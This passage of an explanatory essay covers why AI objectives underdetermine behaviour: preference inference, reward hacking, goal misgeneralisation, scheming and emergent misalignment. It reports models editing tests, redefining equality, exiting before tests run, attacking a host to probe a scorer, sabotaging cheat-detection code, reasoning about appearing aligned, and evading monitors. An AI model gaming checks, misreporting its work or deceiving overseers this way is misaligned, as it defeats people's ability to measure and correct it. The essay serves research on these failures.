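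Pretraining reduces the designers' contribution further. At a conference in February 2026, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, estimated the public text of the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). At 250 words a minute and six bytes a word, one person would need about 127,000 years to read it without a break. Designers can't check that much text by reading it all, unlike the dispatcher, who could have checked her 45 distances.

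Developers select and filter this text and choose the network and the objective, so they supply the learned bias in the sense that they provide the text it is learned from. But they do not know most of what the text contains, and they know even less about which generalisations the network will draw from it.

### The dispute over general intelligence

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the neural network software Keras, used the theorem to argue against an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI system would improve itself faster and faster. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, because no method beats chance across all possible problems, and that intelligence is always specialised for certain kinds of problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the theorem averages over a universe without order. He argued that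 the actual universe is highly ordered, and that one mind can outperform another on a very wide range of its problems.

The dispute returned in December 2025, when LeCun said there is no such thing as general intelligence, since even humans are highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. He accepted that no finite system can get round the theorem and that some specialisation is therefore unavoidable, but claimed that a suitable architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

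*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is a flawed goal. According to The Decoder's summary, definitions that promise true generality conflict with the theorem, and definitions that refer to human abilities are not general. The paper argues that chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. It also argues that even under ideal conditions, a brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

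A simple count supports that last claim. If a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits, it can represent at most 2 to the power 10¹⁵ different rules. A yes-or-no rule for inputs with 60 binary features must give an answer for each of 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible inputs. There are therefore about 2 to the power 10¹⁸ such rules, and the brain can represent almost none of them.

But the same is true of any possible machine, and nearly all of those rules are patternless tables that nobody wants to learn. The count rules out universal intelligence, which Hassabis had not claimed. It does not determine how many of the *orderly* problems a single system can learn, which is an empirical question. The spread of transformers across language, images and tables suggests that the number may be large.

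Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming instead for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do things humans can't. Many people would call such a system general, so much of the disagreement seems to be about what the word means.

### Preferences that behaviour does not reveal

Someone has to supply the scores for a search or the labels for supervised learning. The dispatcher might try to avoid this by having a program watch her best driver and infer what he wants, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this method has its own no-free-lunch problem, which a preference for simplicity does not solve.

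They represent what a person wants as a reward function R, and the way the person turns wants into actions as a *planner* p, which includes any biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's behaviour π, so p(R) = π. The program observes π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose the driver always takes the bridge and never the ford. Each of these pairs explains everything he does:

| What he wants (R) | How he chooses (p) |
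|---|---|
| Dry parcels | He picks the best route for what he wants |
| Wet parcels | He picks the worst route for what he wants |
| Nothing | He takes the bridge out of habit, whatever he wants |
| To take the bridge, for its own sake | He does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is that one planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Whatever an assistant does on the driver's behalf, the driver could have a reward function for which the assistant's loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

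Tasting the last two kinds of oatmeal would settle which rule was right, but here no further observation can help choose between the pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program is already given what the driver would do in every situation, and all the pairs predict that same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, give two reasons why it does not favour the first row. The first is that the last two rows are among the simplest pairs available. Any correct pair must contain enough information to reproduce the driver's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The last two rows are hardly more complex than this description, because one can build them from it with a few lines of code, by adding a planner that ignores rewards or a reward for doing whatever the driver does.

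Second, negating both the reward and the planner in the correct pair gives a driver who wants the opposite and always plans against his own wishes. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact reverse. Both results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Someone could design a language that gave the correct pair the shortest code, but they would have to know the correct pair already.

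Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that a realistic account of a person is *more* complex than the empty ones, so a program that favours simpler accounts would select against it. An accurate planner would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes the price they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine. People also disagree about which choices count as mistakes, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument from minus signs is enough to make the case against simplicity without it.

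People often agree in their judgements of each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what is roughly rational, and that they did not get these from observation alone. A program that watched the driver would need some of the same assumptions to tell that he wants the parcels to stay dry.

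## Trained systems that score well in ways their developers did not want

Since a program cannot infer people's wishes from their behaviour alone, developers usually write a reward or train one program to predict how people would judge another's work. Training then pushes the system towards whatever earns a high reward, which may not be what the developers wanted. *Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. Evolutionary algorithms have done this by producing towers that fall over and programs that return empty lists, and systems trained by reinforcement learning do it too.

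### A proxy reward and a true reward

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *true reward* measures what the designers want, and the *proxy reward* is the one they use in training. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

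J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no switch between two policies does this, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

Suppose the dispatcher trains a self-driving van and rewards it for the number of parcels it delivers in a shift. This number is the proxy reward. The true reward is the number of points she would give the shift if she could take into account everything she cares about. The ford is quicker than the bridge but soaks the parcels, so switching to it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. She closes the ford, which leaves three policies.

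| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the van in the yard | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bridge | 4 | 8 |
| Take the motorway | 10 | 10 |

Both rewards rank the policies in the same order, so the pair is unhackable as long as the van has only these three. But a policy can also involve chance. If a coin toss each morning decides whether the van takes the yard or the motorway, it averages 5 on both rewards. Switching from the bridge to the coin toss raises the proxy reward from 4 to 5 and lowers the true reward from 8 to 5. The same problem arises with any mixture of the yard and the motorway that uses the motorway on between 40% and 80% of days.

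She can fix this by raising the bridge's proxy reward to 8. The bridge's true reward is four-fifths of the way from the yard's to the motorway's, and its proxy reward has to be four-fifths of the way between theirs too. The proxy then ranks every mixture exactly as the true reward does, but to choose that number she has to know how much she values the bridge.

### When a proxy cannot mislead

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which is roughly a policy together with every slight adjustment of its probabilities. On such a set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same reward and so cannot guide training.

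The proof relies on the fact that average reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps usually counting for less. Each reward therefore divides the space of possible frequencies into flat, parallel layers of equal value. If the layers of two rewards run in different directions, one can always move up through the first set while moving down through the second.

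Developers rarely meet the condition for safety because they use a proxy precisely when they cannot write down the true reward. Considering only policies with close to the maximum proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic policies, does not help because both sets also contain open sets.

When the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, but it can be hard to recognise. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If all three rooms matter equally, it is safe to reward the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, but not only for the attic, because a clean attic would then score higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding the number of clean rooms is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, this is no longer safe, because cleaning the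 attic and bedroom would score higher than cleaning the kitchen, even though those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together.

The theorem proves that a bad switch exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". The definition treats the two rewards alike, so it also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true one, such as a robot solving climate change instead of learning to wash dishes. The theorem may not cover a neural network with fewer weights than there are combinations of situation and action, because such a network cannot adjust every action's probability independently.

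*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is easier to satisfy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. A van that soaks most of its parcels in the ford would count as reward hacking if the base policy is to take the bridge, but perhaps not if the base policy is to stay in the yard.

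### From boat races to over-optimisation

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described the best-known early case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The agent earned reward for collecting items along the course, and it learned to circle and collect them repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

In 2022 Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested systematically for such failures by building imperfect proxy rewards for nine settings. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. Sometimes both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising.

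Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported a similar rise and fall in language models the same year. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, and optimised a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models. The answers' gold score improved at first and then declined as optimisation continued, a pattern researchers call *over-optimisation*.

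Even random search can over-optimise a score. Suppose a grader scores most answers at their true worth, which is spread evenly between 0 and 10, but one answer in 10,000 is worthless and triggers a bug that gives it 100. Someone draws answers at random and keeps the highest-scoring one. With 10 draws, the answer she keeps is worth 9.1 on average, and with 100 draws it is worth 9.8. With 10,000 draws the average falls to 3.7, because she has probably found the bug, and with 100,000 it is almost zero. Checking the grader on 300 random answers beforehand would have had only about a 3% chance of revealing the bug.

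### Measurements on recent models

Some current language models cheat even though they can usually describe what a user wants, unlike the agent in the boat race, which knew nothing about racing. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, documents this for o3, a model OpenAI released that year. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that disabled part of the timing and looked up the answer that the scoring code had already calculated.

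METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of research-engineering tasks, reward hacking appeared in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate, and in every run of one task. This may be because the model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, where the tasks were also harder. METR warns that it may have missed many cases, because its two detection methods each found some that the other missed.

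When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat was what the user intended, o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating did fit the user's intention. Telling it not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried this with 20 runs per instruction. METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in a comparable way, although testers earned more for better scores. The humans did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

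Distinguishing cheating from an ingenious solution often takes an expert. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test requires a wrong answer, such as 5 where the correct output is 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers at once. The instructions take priority, so every pass counts as cheating and the ideal score is zero.

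GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve large software projects, and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test, counted how often the test had called them, or changed the meaning of "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

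Cheating is less common on tasks that have an honest solution, as most real tasks do. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on work such as cleaning data and searching logs, and left in shortcuts like those that public benchmarks often contain. The share of runs in which a model used the shortcuts ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero).

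Models also cheat on tasks that don't involve programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no code. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer service agent was supposed to send every customer a link to rate it, but could raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry customers. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings.

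By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to disrupt the measurement of ability itself. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different answers:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
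| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It normally counts cheating runs as failures, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though it thinks the wording of the tasks can also affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

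In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (quoted in SC Magazine UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*).

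### Whether these are only badly written objectives

A sceptic could say that the only fault lies with whoever wrote the scorers, because these systems did what their scorers rewarded. This is partly true by definition, since specification gaming requires a gap between the proxy and the true reward.

A faulty scorer does not explain why some models exploit it and others don't. Thaman gave 13 models the same tasks with the same shortcuts. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share a design and the same initial training on text, but V3 then learned mostly from examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement. V3 exploited the shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that this training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

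METR also points out that a model receives no reward during METR's tests, so the scorer that o3 exploited was not the objective o3 was trained on. METR explains that cheating earned reward in training and that the habit carried over to similar tasks. If so, the cause may still be a badly written objective, but one used in training, which outsiders cannot inspect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training taught.

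The sceptic has a stronger case against some of the individual tests. Thaman counts it as an exploit when a model copies answers from an index file that the instructions neither mention nor forbid, though a hurried human analyst might do the same in good conscience. The loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench includes instructions both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so a model that passes a faulty test is obeying part of its instructions. Such ambiguity probably inflates some of the rates, but it does not explain the runs in which o3 cheated and then acknowledged that its plan went against the user's intention.

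Even where the sceptic is right, this does not support the no-free-lunch argument, because people who write a bad objective by mistake do not intend the behaviour it rewards, just as Sims did not intend his creatures to fall over.

### The argument that misspecification is unavoidable

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody could write the objective well for a general-purpose AI system. If so, calling such an objective "badly written" wrongly suggests that a more careful author could have done it.

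They begin with training, which never delivers the best possible system for a given objective. The shortfall is the sum of three errors, none of which can be negative:

- *Approximation error* arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every policy.
- *Estimation error* arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet.
- *Optimisation error* arises because training stops before it finds the best settings of the weights.

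The shortfall is zero only if all three are zero. That never happens in practice, so developers would miss their target even with a perfect objective.

They would not have a perfect objective either, because training needs an explicit formula, and people's wishes are vague, depend on context and do not cover unusual cases. People disagree about what counts as fair or truthful, and even one person's choices are often inconsistent. Developers can train a reward model on human judgements instead of writing a formula, but that model has the same three errors.

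To show why a small gap might matter, Maier and colleagues use recent mathematical work on *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Let M be the proxy, G the true goal and ξ = M − G the difference between them. They consider only the candidates with the highest M, and keep raising the cutoff. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme values of ξ, the top scorers are mostly good. As extreme values of ξ become relatively more common, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls to zero, and further optimisation achieves nothing. If they become more common still, the correlation turns negative and optimisation does harm. The grader with the bug is a simple example of this harm, since its highest scorers are all worthless.

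Nobody can write down G for a general-purpose system, so nobody can work out in advance when further optimisation starts to cause harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, which they could impose by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent.

Their claim that perfect specification is impossible is convincing for goals such as satisfying human preferences, but many narrower tasks are easy to specify exactly. A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, and GenProg's empty list would have failed a test for both conditions. But users also want the program to leave their other files alone, which the test does not check. Skalse and colleagues make this point more generally, as their theorem implies that if the reward for a narrow task is a proxy for everything people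 value, the two are hackable.

The argument that the gap will be harmful is weaker than the argument that it is unavoidable. The mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions, and Maier and colleagues accept that nobody can know how ξ behaves for a real system. They still call the harmful case a "plausible default", because a proxy for complex preferences leaves many things unconstrained and the difference could grow along any of them. This is a reason for caution, but not evidence of how often harm occurs. Training errors can also help. Early stopping, one of the limits they propose, deliberately leaves some optimisation error in place.

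### How far repairs have worked

The practical reply to Maier and colleagues is that developers can find loopholes and close them, as Ofria eventually did with his self-copying programs. Several experiments have measured how much cheating remains after a repair:

| Repair | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to stop and explain faulty tests (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
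| The same | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Let the model hand an impossible task back to a human (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Protect the scorer and hide files the task does not need, among other changes (Thaman) | Average over 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% |

Thaman's result is the most encouraging, because the models completed almost as many tasks after the repair (82.8%) as before it (83.2%). The changes were also simple, and few public benchmarks make them.

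Other fixes had drawbacks or were incomplete. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that loss, though models could still write programs that recognised particular tests. Giving models the option to hand a task back reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the OpenAI models.

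Instructions have had mixed results. The strict prompt that almost ended GPT-5's cheating on short puzzles reduced it only from 66% to 54% on the larger software projects, and METR's instructions barely affected o3. The strict prompt may have worked better than METR's instructions because it told the model to stop and report the fault instead, whereas METR only told o3 how to behave while it continued the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that naming and forbidding the exact exploit reduced gaming in every model but one, which rarely gamed to begin with. They note that developers outside a test would seldom know every exploit in advance.

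Repairs may also need to improve as tasks get harder. Thaman made the tasks more difficult, with more data and tighter limits, but left the same shortcuts in place. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to mean much alone. A model's clean record on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about hard ones, though this result does not show that a protected scorer fails on difficult tasks. Thaman expects repairs to have diminishing returns unless evaluations improve along with the models.

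Developers can also repair the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy, and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected reward earns at least as much true reward as a chosen reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. For example, if the reference policy keeps a delivery van in the yard, a policy that soaks most of the parcels might still satisfy the guarantee.

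METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a second model, acting as a monitor, detects cheating also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. It cited experiments in which strong training against a monitor taught models to evade it. METR suggested using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring code instead of punishing the model. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection.

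## Behaviour that the training objective leaves undetermined

In specification gaming, the objective rewards behaviour that the designers did not want. A trained system can also do things that its objective never rewarded, because the objective scores its behaviour only in situations that come up during training.

Suppose a dispatcher trains a self-driving van to turn left or right at each of 20 junctions. The training trips pass only 12 of them, and at each of those one turn is better than the other. The van's turns at the other eight do not affect its reward, so 2⁸ = 256 policies share the top score. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's weights can do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which setting training finds depends on the learner's inductive bias and on chance,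 such as the random starting weights.

The van will still do something at the eight junctions. The same weights control all 20 turns, so each update that improves a turn at one of the first 12 may also change what the van does at the other eight. If its network tends to learn simple rules, the van may turn towards the town centre at every junction.

According to the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, training data alone give no information about inputs outside the training set. It follows that an objective and a set of training data do not settle what a system does on even one unseen input. If the designers have specified only these, the theorem is a reason to expect behaviour that they did not specify. People who use the no-free-lunch argument draw a different inference from the theorem, that designers must have supplied whatever makes a system succeed on unseen inputs.

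The designers also chose the network and the training method, but they seldom know a network's bias well enough to foresee its effects.

The theorem also does not imply that the unspecified behaviour will be bad. The van may take the best turn at all eight junctions, just as a spam filter usually labels new emails correctly.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the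 coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal, one that matched the objective in training. It differs from specification gaming, where the unintended behaviour scores well, because an agent that reaches the wall without the coin scores nothing. The reward rule was correct, including on the new levels. But no agent in training could reach the end of a level and miss the coin, so the zero score for doing so never affected the weights.

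Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

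Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper to promote their company's method, which generates two guesses at the true reward and has a person choose between them. The method raised the success rate to 71.70%, but the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a bias settled a choice that the reward had left open. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. The right colour and the right shape always came together in training, so pursuing either one earned the same reward. When the agent was then given a maze containing a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

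Goal misgeneralisation also occurs without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Each example had exactly two unknowns. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but in every example the computer had asked a question first.

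In another of their cases, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included its past rewards, which were evidence that something was wrong.

### How much variety prevents it

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that larger shares reduced it further. They did not test shares between 0 and 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three simple maze games with a mouse to test shares from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. The table shows how large a share of the levels had to separate the two goals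 for ordinary training to produce the intended behaviour.

| What the reward was for | What usually went with it in training | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Reaching the cheese | Reaching a dish | About 1% |
| Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

Training can still produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal when only a small share of levels separate it from the intended one. Suppose the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals require different behaviour in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner can lose at most 0.01 of its average reward. If training stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may produce that mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, if the share of separating levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average reward,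 some policy within that shortfall pursues the wrong goal completely. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, but the experiments show that training can find it.

They propose choosing levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and what the current policy earns there. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so this method chooses those levels more often. In the corner game, every version of the method worked with a share of 1%. In the game with keys, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible reward badly. The method also needs a source of levels where the goals lead to different behaviour, and a reward that is correct on those levels.

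The kind of variety in training matters as well as the amount. *coinrun videos*, a web page of recordings, describes an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and learned to get the coin wherever it was. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

### Whether a trained system has an objective of its own

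We naturally describe the CoinRun agent as wanting to reach the wall. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed that a trained network could have a goal in a more literal sense. Training is a search through settings of weights, and it might find a network that itself searches, comparing possible actions or plans and choosing the one that scores best on an internal objective. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its internal objective a *mesa-objective*.

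The usual analogy is with evolution, which selected people for how many descendants they left, yet people care about food and love. If a network's internal objective agreed with the training objective only on the training data, the network could plan skilfully towards the wrong goal on other data. The most worrying case, which researchers now usually call *scheming*, is a system that understands it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its objective.

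The internal objective could not be a copy of the training objective, because the training objective scores whole settings of the weights, while the internal one would score moves or plans. One can compare them only indirectly, for example by the behaviour each favours.

CoinRun is not evidence for this hypothesis, as Langosco and colleagues make clear, because a network can run to the right without comparing any plans. Their agent may not even have had a single goal. The part of its network that chose the moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to assign high value to the end wall. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running in all 114 trials in which it got that far, although the estimate was highest just before the wall.

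The researcher Alex Turner raised a different objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that nothing in this process requires the system to adopt reward as its goal. Turner is right about the mechanism, and the CoinRun agent illustrates it well, since it ran past the only thing that earned reward. But Hubinger and colleagues also expect a gap between the training objective and what drives the trained system, so the objection is stronger against anyone who infers a system's goal directly from its reward function, whether to reassure people or to alarm them.

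Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope doubt that inner goals explain much. In the AI Optimists blog's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Although this system has an explicit internal objective, they expect it to exploit flaws in the second program if it has enough plans to choose from, for example by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They do not expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. They conclude that a goal is only a way of summarising behaviour.

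Behaviour can be unspecified whether a system plans towards a goal or has only a collection of habits. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation does not require a network to represent a goal. The disagreement over which description is right matters more for predicting what a system will do next, because a system that plans towards a goal could find new ways to reach it, whereas one with only habits would be less flexible.

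### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished language model by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that this can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with a security hole and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

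On eight questions that the researchers selected, the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave answers they classed as misaligned about 20% of the time. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and a model fine-tuned on secure code gave few if any. In the most informative control, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model also gave almost no misaligned answers.

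The two sets of insecure examples trained the model to write the same code, but the requests implied different reasons for writing it. This difference was enough to change what the model said about ruling the world, a subject that neither set mentioned. Learning to write the code therefore did not determine how the model behaved elsewhere.

The 20% figure is not a general rate, since the rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases for some models. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with other data, namely bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They saw rates of up to 40%, and found the effect even in a model with half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI also produced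 it by reinforcement learning, and found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it.

In follow-up work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training a model to give bad medical advice also changes its behaviour on other subjects. They could confine the change to medical advice, but only by adding a penalty for changing behaviour elsewhere. The general change fitted the training data with a smaller adjustment to the weights and was more stable. This suggests that the general change comes from the learner's inductive bias, since the narrow one would have fitted the data too.

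Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, examined what happens when a model learns to exploit its training tasks. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit with a success code before the tests run. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that were open to these cheats, and, as expected, it learned to cheat.

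The model also began to misbehave in ways that the tasks did not reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked what its goals were, about half of its responses included reasoning on how to appear aligned while pursuing something else. These effects did not appear when the researchers prevented the cheating in training. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

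The researchers then added a line to the model's training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The tasks rewarded the same exploits with and without the added line, so the reward for cheating cannot by itself explain how the model behaved elsewhere. Anthropic's explanation is that the model had learned from its original training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission weakened the association. This is plausible and would also account for the result of the control with the security class.

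This experiment is closer to ordinary practice than Betley and colleagues' because the tasks were real. But the researchers told the model about the cheats and chose tasks where those cheats would work, so the rates don't show how often normal training produces these results.

### Counting the policies that fit

Some people infer danger from the large number of badly behaved policies that fit the training data. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, a draw from it will probably be an X. In the van example, if one of the two turns is better at each of the eight untested junctions, 255 of the 256 top-scoring policies take at least one wrong turn.

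Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses an argument that training should be expected, other things equal, to produce a schemer. According to this argument, a system that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers that earn high reward.

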